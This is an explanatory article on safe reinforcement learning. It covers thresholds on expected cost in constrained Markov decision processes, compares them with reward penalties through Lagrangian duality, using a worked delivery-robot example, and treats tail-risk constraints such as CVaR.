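# Thresholds on expected risk as safety specifications in reinforcement learning

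## What does a threshold on expected risk say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Its designers supply the score as a stream of numbers called the reward. In safe reinforcement learning, they also supply one or more cost functions, each of which counts or weighs unsafe events of one kind, such as collisions. For each cost function, they set a threshold, which is the highest expected total they will accept. The threshold is a specification that defines which behaviour is acceptable before anyone has decided how to train for it. It replaces the request "make it safe" with a number that someone can check.

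### States, actions and policies

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is, how much charge it has left, and whether someone is in its way. An action is something the agent can do in that state. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include any part of the history that affects what happens next. If a robot's brakes fade after ten hard stops, the state has to include the number of hard stops so far.

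A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The rule may be fixed (always turn left at this junction) or random (turn left seven times in ten). An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one delivery. Because the environment and sometimes the policy are random, the same policy can earn different total rewards in different episodes. We therefore use the expected total reward of a policy π, written J_r(π), which is the mean over an unlimited number of episodes.

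Many versions of the model discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from the start by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, every step counts the same. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. The choice of γ is often a technicality for rewards, but it changes what a threshold on costs means, as explained below.

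### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the costs. Each cost function c_i produces a number at every step, J_ci(π) is the expected total of those numbers under the policy π, and d_i is the threshold for that cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π

subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i

The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost of each kind is no higher than the threshold for that kind. A policy that meets every threshold is feasible, in the sense used in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

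A policy must meet each threshold separately. If a robot has separate limits on collisions and noise, running a quieter motor does not allow it to exceed the collision limit. A policy also gains nothing by staying far below a limit. Under a threshold of 1%, collision risks of 0.2% and 0.9% are equally good, so only the reward determines which policy is better.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe a threshold on expected risk as one of the most popular ways to write a safety constraint. They say it is popular because the expected total cost has the same mathematical form as the expected total reward, so any method that estimates one can also estimate the other.

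The definition leaves open where episodes start. Wachi and colleagues average the cost over a distribution of starting states. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, instead requires the expected cost to stay within the threshold from every state. A policy can meet the first requirement and fail the second. If a robot starts nine runs in ten from a depot where its collision risk is 0.5%, and the tenth from a depot where the risk is 5%, its average risk is 0.95%. That meets a threshold of 1%, although anyone who works near the second depot faces five times the threshold. The stricter requirement may be impossible to meet, because there may be starting states from which no policy is feasible, as Zadorojniy (2004) points out in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*.

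A small example avoids this complication because it has a single starting point. A robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer by one of two routes. The fast route crosses a busy yard, earns an expected reward of 10 per trip, and ends in a collision with probability 4%. The slow route goes round the yard, earns 6, and ends in a collision with probability 0.5%. The cost function assigns 1 to a collision and 0 to everything else. A collision ends the trip, so a trip's total cost is at most 1. The operator sets the threshold at 0.01, which corresponds to a collision risk of 1% per trip.

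| | Expected reward per trip | Collision risk per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4% |
| Slow route | 6 | 0.5% |
| Threshold | none | 1% |

A policy here is a rule for picking a route at the depot. The rule may be random, and the best one is.

### Unsafe events and breaches

Collisions can still happen under a threshold of "at most 1%". A collision is an unsafe event in a particular episode, while a breach means that the policy's expected cost exceeds the threshold. Either can occur without the other.

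Watching a single delivery cannot show whether a policy is feasible, because the threshold limits expected cost, not the outcome of each trip. A policy that always takes the slow route has an expected cost of 0.005 per trip and meets the threshold, although the chance of at least one collision over 100 trips is about 39%. Always taking the fast route violates the threshold from the first trip, even if the first 25 trips all pass without a collision, which has about a 36% chance of happening. The threshold applies per episode, so the number of accidents it permits grows with use. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day with a collision risk of exactly 1% per trip will have about 100 collisions a day and still meet its specification.

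*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can satisfy its cost budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, so it adds a separate check on each action. For some tasks, an expectation is the wrong quantity to limit. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), gives the example of a robot that collects items on battery power. If the goal is to keep the battery from running flat, a limit on average energy use is of little help, and a limit on the probability of running flat (a chance constraint) fits better.

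### From machine maintenance to learning agents

This form of problem appeared in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, fleets and networks, before reinforcement learning was a field. *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (Derman, 1963) considers a machine that wears out. Someone inspects it periodically, classifies its condition and decides whether to replace it. Derman looked for the rule that maximizes the expected time between replacements while keeping the probabilities of replacement through certain undesirable conditions within prescribed limits. A reinforcement learning problem with a threshold on expected risk has the same form, with a robot in place of the machine and a reward in place of the time between replacements.

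Two results from the 1960s shaped later work. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear inequalities, can handle decision problems with many side constraints. Such constraints are hard to handle with dynamic programming, the standard method, which solves decision problems backwards from the end. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, set a single bound on the probability that equipment fails in service, and found that the best rule for equipment that ages is simply to replace it once its wear reaches a certain limit, with an element of chance in the decision.

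Randomization appears again in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, where Beutler and Ross (1985) studied systems with a hard limit on their long-run average cost. They gave the prevalence of system crashes as an example of what an operator might want to limit. Under a condition on which states the system can reach, they proved that if any policy can meet the limit, the best such policy either follows one fixed rule or flips a biased coin at each step to choose between two fixed rules.

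Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the theory the unified treatment that later authors cite. The controller in that book minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, which are mostly network engineering concerns such as delay and lost traffic. Hard limits are of interest in this setting because networks make commitments to their users. Altman's survey *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that contract with each user to guarantee bounds on delay, loss and throughput for the whole session. Zadorojniy gives about 0.1 second as a typical delay that a voice call tolerates. A controller that has to respect such a bound while optimising something else faces the same mathematical problem as the delivery robot, although a late packet is much less serious than an accident.

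The classical methods generally start from known transition probabilities, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has only its own experience, real or simulated. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, applied the constraint to this setting and used the second criterion to measure danger, defined as the probability of entering a fatal state. The CMDP has since become the usual way to state a safe reinforcement learning problem. Wachi and colleagues trace it to Altman and list robotics, driving, healthcare and the training of language models among its uses. *SGPC*, a training method from November 2026, still starts from the same definition.

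### Risk as the probability of an error

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives the clearest account of what the threshold can mean. Its motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield. Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate for the reward to also reflect the harm of an explosion, especially where lives are at stake, so they represented the danger with a separate function.

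Certain states are marked as error states. These states are terminal, so the agent's control ends once the process enters one. The risk of a state x under a policy π, written ρ(x), is the probability that a run which starts in x and follows π ever enters an error state. This risk is a special case of an expected total cost, and the proof takes a few lines.

1. Define a cost that is 1 at the single step just after the run enters an error state, and 0 at every other step.
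2. Let C be the plain sum of these costs over the whole run, with no discounting. An error ends the run, so the cost of 1 can occur at most once. C is therefore 1 if the run meets an error and 0 if it does not.
3. The expected value of C is 1 × P(error) + 0 × P(no error), which is P(error), which is ρ(x).

(The cost falls just after entry so that the sum also comes out right for a run that begins in an error state, where the risk is 1 by definition.)

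So a limit on the probability of a fatal error is a limit on an expected total cost, and all results for CMDPs with undiscounted costs apply to it. For the delivery robot, "expected cost at most 0.01" and "collision probability at most 1%" are the same requirement.

The proof relies on two assumptions, the first of which is that the error happens at most once. Suppose instead that a robot scrapes a wall three times on 1% of its trips and never on the others. The probability of any scrape on a trip is then 0.01, but the expected number of scrapes is 0.03. The expected count is always at least as large as the probability, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace limits on probability with limits on expected cost. A threshold on the expected count therefore still caps the probability, but it may be stricter than the operator intended.

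Discounting causes the opposite error, which is worse. Geibel and Wysotzki note that a discounted risk underestimates the actual one, because errors far in the future count for almost nothing. For example, if γ = 0.99 and a policy is certain to crash, with the cost arriving at step 459, its discounted expected cost is 0.99 to the power 459, or about 0.0099, so it meets a threshold of 0.01. Geibel and Wysotzki also mention a coherent reading of the discounted figure, in which 1 − γ is the probability, at each step, that the run stops for some outside reason, and only errors that happen before then count. But few people who ask for a 1% limit on collisions have that in mind. Definitions in current use differ on whether to discount the cost, so a threshold is an incomplete specification without its discount factor. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026)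 discounts both reward and cost, while *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* discounts only the reward.

Geibel and Wysotzki describe their threshold ω as "the risk we are willing to accept". They aim to earn as much as possible while the risk stays at or below ω, and they say that they are not trying to minimise risk. They show the difference in a toy experiment. An agent moves on a six-by-six grid whose left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is right beside those edges and another is in the far corner. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in a wrong direction. The policy with the least risk sends the agent on the longer walk to the far goal even from some squares close to the near one, and its average value is 0.442. The policy with the highest value scores 0.46, but its risk from two squares exceeds the chosen ω of 0.13. The choices of the policy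 they finally accept fall between those of the other two, and its risk is at most 0.13 from every square except the error states.

In their main experiment, a stricter risk threshold led to worse performance. A controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column (a device that separates two liquids), over sixteen time steps with random inflow. The reward is highest when the outflow stays at 0.8, and an error occurs if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. The learned controllers' total squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02 with an accepted risk of 10%, and about 0.008 with an accepted risk of 20%. In a harder version, which also limits the concentrations of the two substances, the lowest risk that the method reached was 6.2%. It would therefore have given no controller to an operator who required 5%, though the authors expected better measurements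 to lower this figure.

### Why this is not variance

In finance, and in much of the earlier work on reinforcement learning, "risk" instead means the variance of the return, which measures how widely the total reward scatters around its mean from one episode to the next. Variance matters to an investor who dislikes surprises, but it can fail completely as a measure of danger. A robot that collides on every trip and earns the same reward each time has a variance of zero and a collision risk of 1.

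The tank is a less artificial example. A controller that ignores the tank level and always sets the outflow to 0.8 earns the highest possible reward in every episode, so its return has no variance and its worst return equals its best. Yet with average inflows the tank level climbs from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps, just below the limit, and slightly higher inflows push it over. Geibel and Wysotzki tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch with a parameter that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse, where risk means the variability of the return. At every setting, the method found the constant outflow of 0.8, because that policy has no risk by this measure.

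## Why set a threshold and not a penalty in the reward?

Instead of setting a threshold, an operator can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision and train the robot with any ordinary algorithm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued against this in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, and wanted researchers to adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to specify safety.

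### The case for constraints

Their argument begins with engineering practice. In systems safety, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and a limit on what the system may do is a natural way to express that. Designers should therefore state safety requirements separately from task requirements. Geibel and Wysotzki had taken the same view of their chemical plant. Separation may also pay off later, although Ray and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. A cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is useful whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be no help with the next. (Critics reply that somebody still has to get the cost function right, which is a dispute of its own.)

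Separation alone does not lead to thresholds, because a designer can write down two separate signals and then add them together with a weight. So the argument needs a premise about the weight. Suppose an operator wants a collision risk of at most 1% and has only a penalty to work with. Somebody has to turn 1% into a number of points. Ray and colleagues hold that no invertible map leads from the desired safety level to the correct penalty, or at least none that a designer can check before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. And even a penalty that gives a safe policy at the end of training does nothing to keep the agent safe along the way. (A threshold does not do this automatically either, as they concede.)

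Ray and colleagues' remaining premise is that safety has a saturation point, a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. The threshold marks that level. A penalty sets no such level, since every avoided collision is worth the same number of points whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%. They prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning for the same reason, because it keeps the signals separate but has no standard counterpart to the threshold.

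Saturation is hard to accept when the harm is an injury. Reducing noise has no further benefit once nobody can hear it, but people who work in the yard would be right to prefer a collision risk of 0.5% to one of 1%. In such cases the threshold is the point at which the operator stops giving up reward for more safety, even though more safety would still be worth having.

### The robot under a threshold and under a penalty

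The delivery robot is simple enough to solve by hand. Let p be the share of trips on which it takes the fast route. Then

expected reward = 6 + 4p

collision risk = 0.005 + 0.035p

A threshold of 0.01 requires p to be at most 0.005/0.035, or 1/7. The reward rises with p, so the best policy takes the fast route with probability 1/7. It earns 6.57 per trip and has a collision risk of exactly 1%.

With a penalty of w points per collision instead of a threshold, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.04w and the slow route 6 − 0.005w. These are equal when w = 4/0.035, or about 114.3. With any smaller penalty, the best policy is always to take the fast route, at a risk of 4%, and with any larger one it is always to take the slow route, at a risk of 0.5%, so no penalty singles out a risk of 1%. An operator who tries penalties of 50, 100 and 110 will see a risk of 4% each time, and then 0.5% at 115.

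In this example, risk is a step function of the penalty, so it has no inverse that would give the operator a penalty for each chosen level of risk. The penalty can also be too high. If the robot may stay in the depot, with no reward and no risk, then any penalty above 1,200 makes staying there the best policy, and an operator who chooses 2,000 to be safe gets no deliveries.

### The Lagrangian

The figure of 114.3 has a second meaning. The standard tool for constrained problems is the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraints in one expression:

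L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_ci(π) − d_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

Each λ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of expected cost. The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its threshold, and it is negative if the policy stays below.

Solving the constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the best policy against an opponent who sees the policy and then sets the nonnegative multipliers to make the Lagrangian L as small as possible. If the policy breaches a threshold, the opponent can raise that threshold's multiplier without limit and drive L towards minus infinity. If the policy meets every threshold, the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, which makes L equal to the expected reward.

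The dual problem reverses the order, so the multipliers λ_i are chosen before the policy. Once they are fixed, the thresholds only add a constant to the objective, and the best policy solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i. This is exactly the penalty approach. Because the policy can be chosen to suit the multipliers, the value of the dual problem is at least as high as that of the constrained problem. The difference is the duality gap.

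For the robot, the Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.005 + 0.035p − 0.01) = 6 + 0.005λ + p(4 − 0.035λ)

If λ is below 114.3, the last bracket is positive, so the best choice is p = 1 and L equals 10 − 0.03λ. If λ is above 114.3, the best choice is p = 0 and L equals 6 + 0.005λ. The first expression decreases as λ rises and the second increases, so L is lowest where they meet, at λ = 114.3. L is 6.57 there, exactly what the robot earns under the threshold, so the gap is zero. The break-even penalty is the Lagrange multiplier.

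The multiplier also measures how much the operator would gain or lose per trip with a looser or stricter limit. For example, raising the threshold from 1% to 1.1% would add 0.114 per trip to the operator's earnings.

If the robot had to commit to one route, its best feasible reward would be 6 while the dual value would still be 6.57, leaving a gap of 0.57. Randomisation closes the gap, both here and in far larger problems.

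### Occupancy measures and the zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved the general result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). The result is surprising because problems with no duality gap are usually convex, and this problem is not convex in the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their results. If one policy turns left at two successive junctions and another turns right at both, a policy that tosses a coin at each junction will often turn once each way and end up somewhere neither of the others goes.

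The remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected total reward is then Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) divided by 1 − γ, and each expected total cost has the same formula with that cost in place of r. All of these are linear in x, even when they are complicated functions of the policy.

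Not every list of shares is possible, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s, the shares must satisfy

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} x(s',a') P(s | s',a')

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These conditions are linear too. The whole constrained problem becomes a linear programme: choose non-negative numbers x(s,a) that satisfy the conditions above and keep each Σ c_i(s,a) x(s,a) at or below (1 − γ) d_i, so as to make Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) as large as possible. The policy follows from the solution, because the probability of action a in state s is x(s,a) divided by the total for that state. The robot makes a single decision, so its linear programme has only two unknowns, the shares of the two routes, and the answer is 1/7 and 6/7.

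Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains this construction and draws several consequences from the work of Altman and Eugene Feinberg. With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, so the robot, with one constraint, needs one coin. If the coin is banned, even checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A company may still want the ban, because it may find it hard to explain to an injured person that the robot went through the yard because of a random number. The linear programme also requires the reward and all the costs to share one discount factor. With many constraints and different discount factors, checking feasibility is again NP-hard.

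The proof that the gap is zero takes four steps. Write R(d) for the best expected reward under a threshold d.

1. Take two different thresholds, and the occupancy measure of the best policy under each.
2. Any weighted average of the two measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy.
3. Reward and cost are linear in the measure, so this policy earns the average of the two rewards and incurs the average of the two costs. R at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two values of R. In other words, the graph of R is concave: it never bends upwards.
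4. A straight line can therefore touch the graph at the operator's threshold without passing below it anywhere. The slope of that line is the multiplier, and at that price the dual value equals the constrained value.

The last step requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare. This ensures that the line has a finite slope. The robot example satisfies the condition because the slow route's risk of 0.5% is below the 1% threshold. Paternain and colleagues also assume that rewards are bounded. They extend the result to neural network policies, for which a flexible enough network can make the gap as small as desired.

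The result can fail in a case that matters for safety, when designers know the transition probabilities only within a range and want the threshold to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is above zero but vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. Step 2 fails because a policy that blends two others under one set of transition probabilities need not blend them under another.

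### Is a threshold only a penalty in disguise?

If the duality gap is zero, every threshold has a penalty weight at which the penalised problem has the same value. A sceptic can therefore argue that the threshold adds nothing and that the operator might as well look for the weight. Paternain and colleagues agree that penalties and thresholds give the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost, but they add that the relation between the two is not trivial and that the constrained problem is often much simpler to specify.

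The objection confuses the value of the best policy with the policy itself. If the robot's penalty is exactly 4/0.035, every share p has the same penalised value. The policy that takes the fast route one time in seven is among the best, but so is the one that always takes it, at four times the permitted risk. Penalised value doesn't distinguish between them, and the slightest error in the learning algorithm's estimates leads it to take the fast route either always or never.

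Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only playing the same way is safe if the opponent can respond. Similarly, policies can tie on the penalised reward when the penalty weights are at their optimal values, even though some of them don't solve the constrained problem. This must happen whenever only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, because the penalised problem is an ordinary decision problem and so always has a deterministic optimal policy as well.

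*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol task that thresholds can specify but no choice of reward weights can. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step achieves this. Suppose the agent instead earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region for good. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same.

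If an operator rules out choosing between routes at random, there may be no penalty that selects the best route within the threshold. For example, a third route with a reward of 6.3 and a risk of 0.9% would be the best fixed route that meets the threshold. But it beats the slow route only if the penalty is below 75, and the fast route only if the penalty is above about 119, so no penalty selects it. The third route lies just inside the outer, convex envelope of the possible trade-offs, and fixed weights reach only trade-offs on that envelope, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general.

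Even where a suitable penalty exists, its size depends on the environment. A penalty of 120 keeps the original robot on the slow route. The table shows the effect of the same penalty when one fact about the fast route changes.

| Change to the fast route | Break-even penalty | Risk with a penalty of 120 | Share of fast trips under the 1% threshold | Reward under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
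| None | 114.3 | 0.5% | 1/7 | 6.57 |
| Yard is quieter: risk falls to 2% | 266.7 | 2% | 1/3 | 7.33 |
| Yard is busier: risk rises to 8% | 53.3 | 0.5% | 1/15 | 6.27 |
| Parcels pay more: reward rises to 12 | 171.4 | 4% | 1/7 | 6.86 |

In the quieter yard, the risk from the robot with the penalty quadruples, because the fast route is now worth the penalty. A higher reward for parcels raises the risk even more, though the yard is unchanged. Under the threshold, the risk is 1% in every row. The agent still has to learn the new p each time, but the operator does not have to rewrite the specification.

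Kent and Chernova (2020), in *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation*, compared thresholds with weighted penalties on a simulation of Astrobee, a free-flying camera robot on the International Space Station. The robot films an astronaut at work and should avoid collisions, intrusion and heavy use of power. Over three tasks and four sets of priorities, the two methods produced similar rewards and costs. Thresholds were easier to set because each one works as a budget, such as at most 20 units of intrusion and 40 of power. A developer had to run trials to learn what a set of weights would do, and weights tuned for one task could give different costs on another. But planning a three-minute task took about one second with weights, while the linear programme used for thresholds took a median of 237 seconds, far too long for a robot that has to replan when the astronaut does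 something unexpected.

Ramirez and colleagues give a similar account of the search for weights. In one of their examples, a neural network must lose at least half its parameters. Finding an acceptable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also argue that thresholds help with accountability. A statement that the risk is at most 1% is true or false, so other people can check it, and anyone who relaxes it to 2% visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty from 120 to 110 affects the robot more than that change does, but it looks like routine tuning.

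Their criticism applies to fixed weights on the cost itself. They rightly exempt classical methods that penalise only the excess over the threshold. If the robot loses 200 points times the amount by which its risk exceeds 0.01, and nothing otherwise, its best policy is to take the fast route exactly one time in seven. Any factor above 114.3 gives the same result. But this penalty still includes the threshold, and it cannot serve as an ordinary reward because it depends on the policy's overall risk, which cannot be measured from a single trip. Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed weights may be better when safety is one preference among several and has no required level.

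### Can a single reward express a constraint?

Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It implies that some reward should exist that can do what a fixed penalty cannot. Ray and colleagues cite the hypothesis as a reason to believe that cost functions can express a vast range of limits. Szepesvári, however, concludes in a post that constrained problems are genuinely different from ordinary ones, so the hypothesis is too narrow for anyone whose problem includes a constraint.

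Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a stronger version for constrained objectives, which rank every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that doesn't, and rank those that meet it by reward. They showed that if any reward that depends only on the current state and action produces this ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the original signals does too. No weighted sum produces it except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, so outside those cases no such reward can replace the constraint.

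Much depends on whether the reward must rank all policies correctly or only make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also order the imperfect policies correctly. For the robot, no reward meets even the weaker requirement. Its best policy is a coin toss between two routes, and any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes each route optimal on its own. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places CMDPs in a wider class of problems that no stationary reward, meaning one that stays the same over time, can express.

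In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked instead what conditions preferences must meet for a reward to capture them. They give five axioms, four from classical expected utility theory and one about time. Constrained objectives can break two of the classical axioms. One is independence, which requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third option C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. Under the 1% threshold, the slow route is better than the fast one because the fast one is not allowed. If the robot instead stays in the depot on four days out of five, chosen at random, the fast route has an average risk of 0.8% and a reward of 2, and the slow route has a reward of 1.2. Both are then allowed and the fast route is better, so the preference has reversed, as it does in Bowling and colleagues' example.

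Continuity also fails. It requires that some gamble between a better option and a worse one be exactly as good as an option in between. Taking the fast route one time in seven is better than always taking the slow route, which is better than always taking the fast route. But the one-in-seven policy is already at the 1% limit, so a gamble that adds any chance of always taking the fast route is infeasible and therefore worse than the slow route, never equal to it.

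A defender of the single reward has a good argument that these failures show a fault in thresholds rather than in the hypothesis. The break-even penalties in the table are also the penalties that the threshold implies for a collision, and they range from 53 in the busy yard to 267 in the quiet one. A collision does the same harm in both places, so an operator who knew how bad it was would use one penalty everywhere. A threshold is therefore a poor measure of how bad collisions are, but it works better as an instruction. The operator may be unable to justify any particular penalty for an injury, or may be working under a limit that somebody else has set, and in either case the robot has to respect the 1% limit.

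The impossibility results assume that the agent's set of states is fixed, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid them by enlarging that set. They add the current multipliers to what the agent observes and train one policy, with an ordinary reward, to respond well to any multiplier values. In use, the multiplier for a region rises while the agent neglects it and falls while the agent is there, so the multipliers keep track of which regions need more time. The patrolling agent never settles on the optimal policy, but it switches between policies that are each wrong on their own so that its average time in each region is right. In a larger simulation with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

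## What can an average over episodes hide?

A threshold on expected cost limits an average, and policies that behave very differently can have the same average. Suppose the delivery robot's cost function measures damage instead of counting collisions, with 1 unit for a scraped kerb and 100 for a serious crash. Policy A scrapes one kerb on every trip. Policy B has a serious crash on 1% of its trips and does no damage on the rest. Each has an expected cost of 1 per trip, so both meet a threshold of 1.

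| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per trip | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any damage | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of 50 units or more | 0% | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of trips | 1 | 20 |

The last figure for B is 20 because crashes make up one-fifth of its worst 5% of trips, and the other four-fifths cost nothing.

An operator who thinks a crash is exactly as bad as 100 scrapes has no reason to prefer A. But many operators would prefer it, perhaps because they doubt the figure of 100, or because they can pay for frequent small repairs but not for a crash. They cannot express that preference with a threshold on the mean.

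### What a limit on the mean guarantees

A limit on the mean does restrict the worst episodes to some extent, as long as costs are never negative. If C is the total cost of an episode, Markov's inequality states that for any positive amount k

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

The bound holds because episodes with C ≥ k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the mean, and the other episodes contribute at least zero. With a threshold of 1, at most 1% of trips can cause 100 or more units of damage, and at most 10% can cause 10 or more. For k = 1 the bound is 100%, so the threshold does not limit the chance of at least 1 unit of damage.

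The bound is tight when every episode has a cost of either zero or exactly k. Policy B meets it exactly at k = 100, and policy A at k = 1. In other cases the bound can be very loose. For example, B has a 1% chance of a cost of 10 units or more, but the bound allows 10%.

The same argument limits the mean of the worst episodes. The worst 5% of trips contribute 0.05 times their own mean to the overall mean, so under a threshold of 1 their mean is at most 1/0.05, or 20. Policy B also reaches this limit, so by this measure it is as bad as the threshold allows. The operator could keep the mean of the worst 5% to at most 1 by lowering the threshold to 0.05, but that would rule out policy A, whose worst 5% already have a mean of only 1.

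Markov's inequality does not apply if costs can be negative, because good episodes can then offset bad ones in the average. In some training schemes for language models, for example, safe answers can offset unsafe ones.

### Limits on the tail

Instead of the mean, an operator can limit the tail of the cost distribution, meaning its most expensive episodes. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost of an episode reaches some amount k:

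P(C ≥ k) ≤ β

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction q of episodes, and a CVaR constraint requires it to be at most d. The usual formula looks odd at first:

CVaR_q(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q }

The number ν is a guess at the cost where the worst fraction q of trips begins. The formula divides the average excess over ν by q, then adds ν. The result is smallest when the guess is right. For policy B with q = 0.05, the best choice is ν = 0, because more than 95% of trips have zero cost, and the result is 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. For policy A, the best choice is ν = 1. No trip exceeds it, so the result is 1.

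A chance constraint suits a robot with a clear failure state, such as a collision, as Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. But it ignores how far the cost exceeds k. If B's crashes cost 10,000 units instead of 100, B would still satisfy a rule that at most 5% of trips may cost 50 or more, while its CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000. The choice of k can also change which policies pass. A rule that at most 5% of trips may cause any damage accepts B and rejects A.

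### How to train under a tail constraint

Chow and colleagues use a Lagrangian, as for ordinary thresholds, but with ν as an extra unknown. In terms of reward, it is

L(π, ν, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q − d )

Their basic algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then makes three adjustments.

1. It raises ν if more than a fraction q of the episodes cost at least ν, and lowers ν if fewer do. This moves ν towards the edge of the worst fraction.
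2. It changes the policy to earn more reward and to reduce the excess over ν, which it multiplies by λ/q. Episodes that cost less than ν have no effect on this second part.
3. It raises the multiplier λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimate is below d.

The step sizes shrink over time at different rates, so ν adjusts fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues can therefore treat the slower quantities as almost fixed while the faster ones settle. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which need not be the best one overall. For a chance constraint, they drop ν and add a penalty of λ for every episode whose cost reaches k.

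Under a tail constraint, the best action can also depend on the cost accumulated so far in the episode, so some versions of the algorithm add that total to the state.

The first test by Chow and colleagues is a buying problem. A buyer has up to 20 steps to purchase some goods, and at each step the price either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves. Waiting adds a small cost. The buyer wants a low average cost under one of two constraints. The CVaR constraint limits the mean cost over the worst 5% of runs to 3, and the chance constraint limits the probability that the cost reaches 3 to 5%. Without a constraint, the basic algorithm found a policy with a mean cost of 1.18 and a mean of 4.46 over the worst 5% of runs. With the CVaR constraint, both figures were 2.00, so the buyer paid almost the same amount every time, but about 70% more on average than without the constraint. This policy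 was more cautious than the limit of 3 required, which Chow and colleagues attribute to a local optimum.

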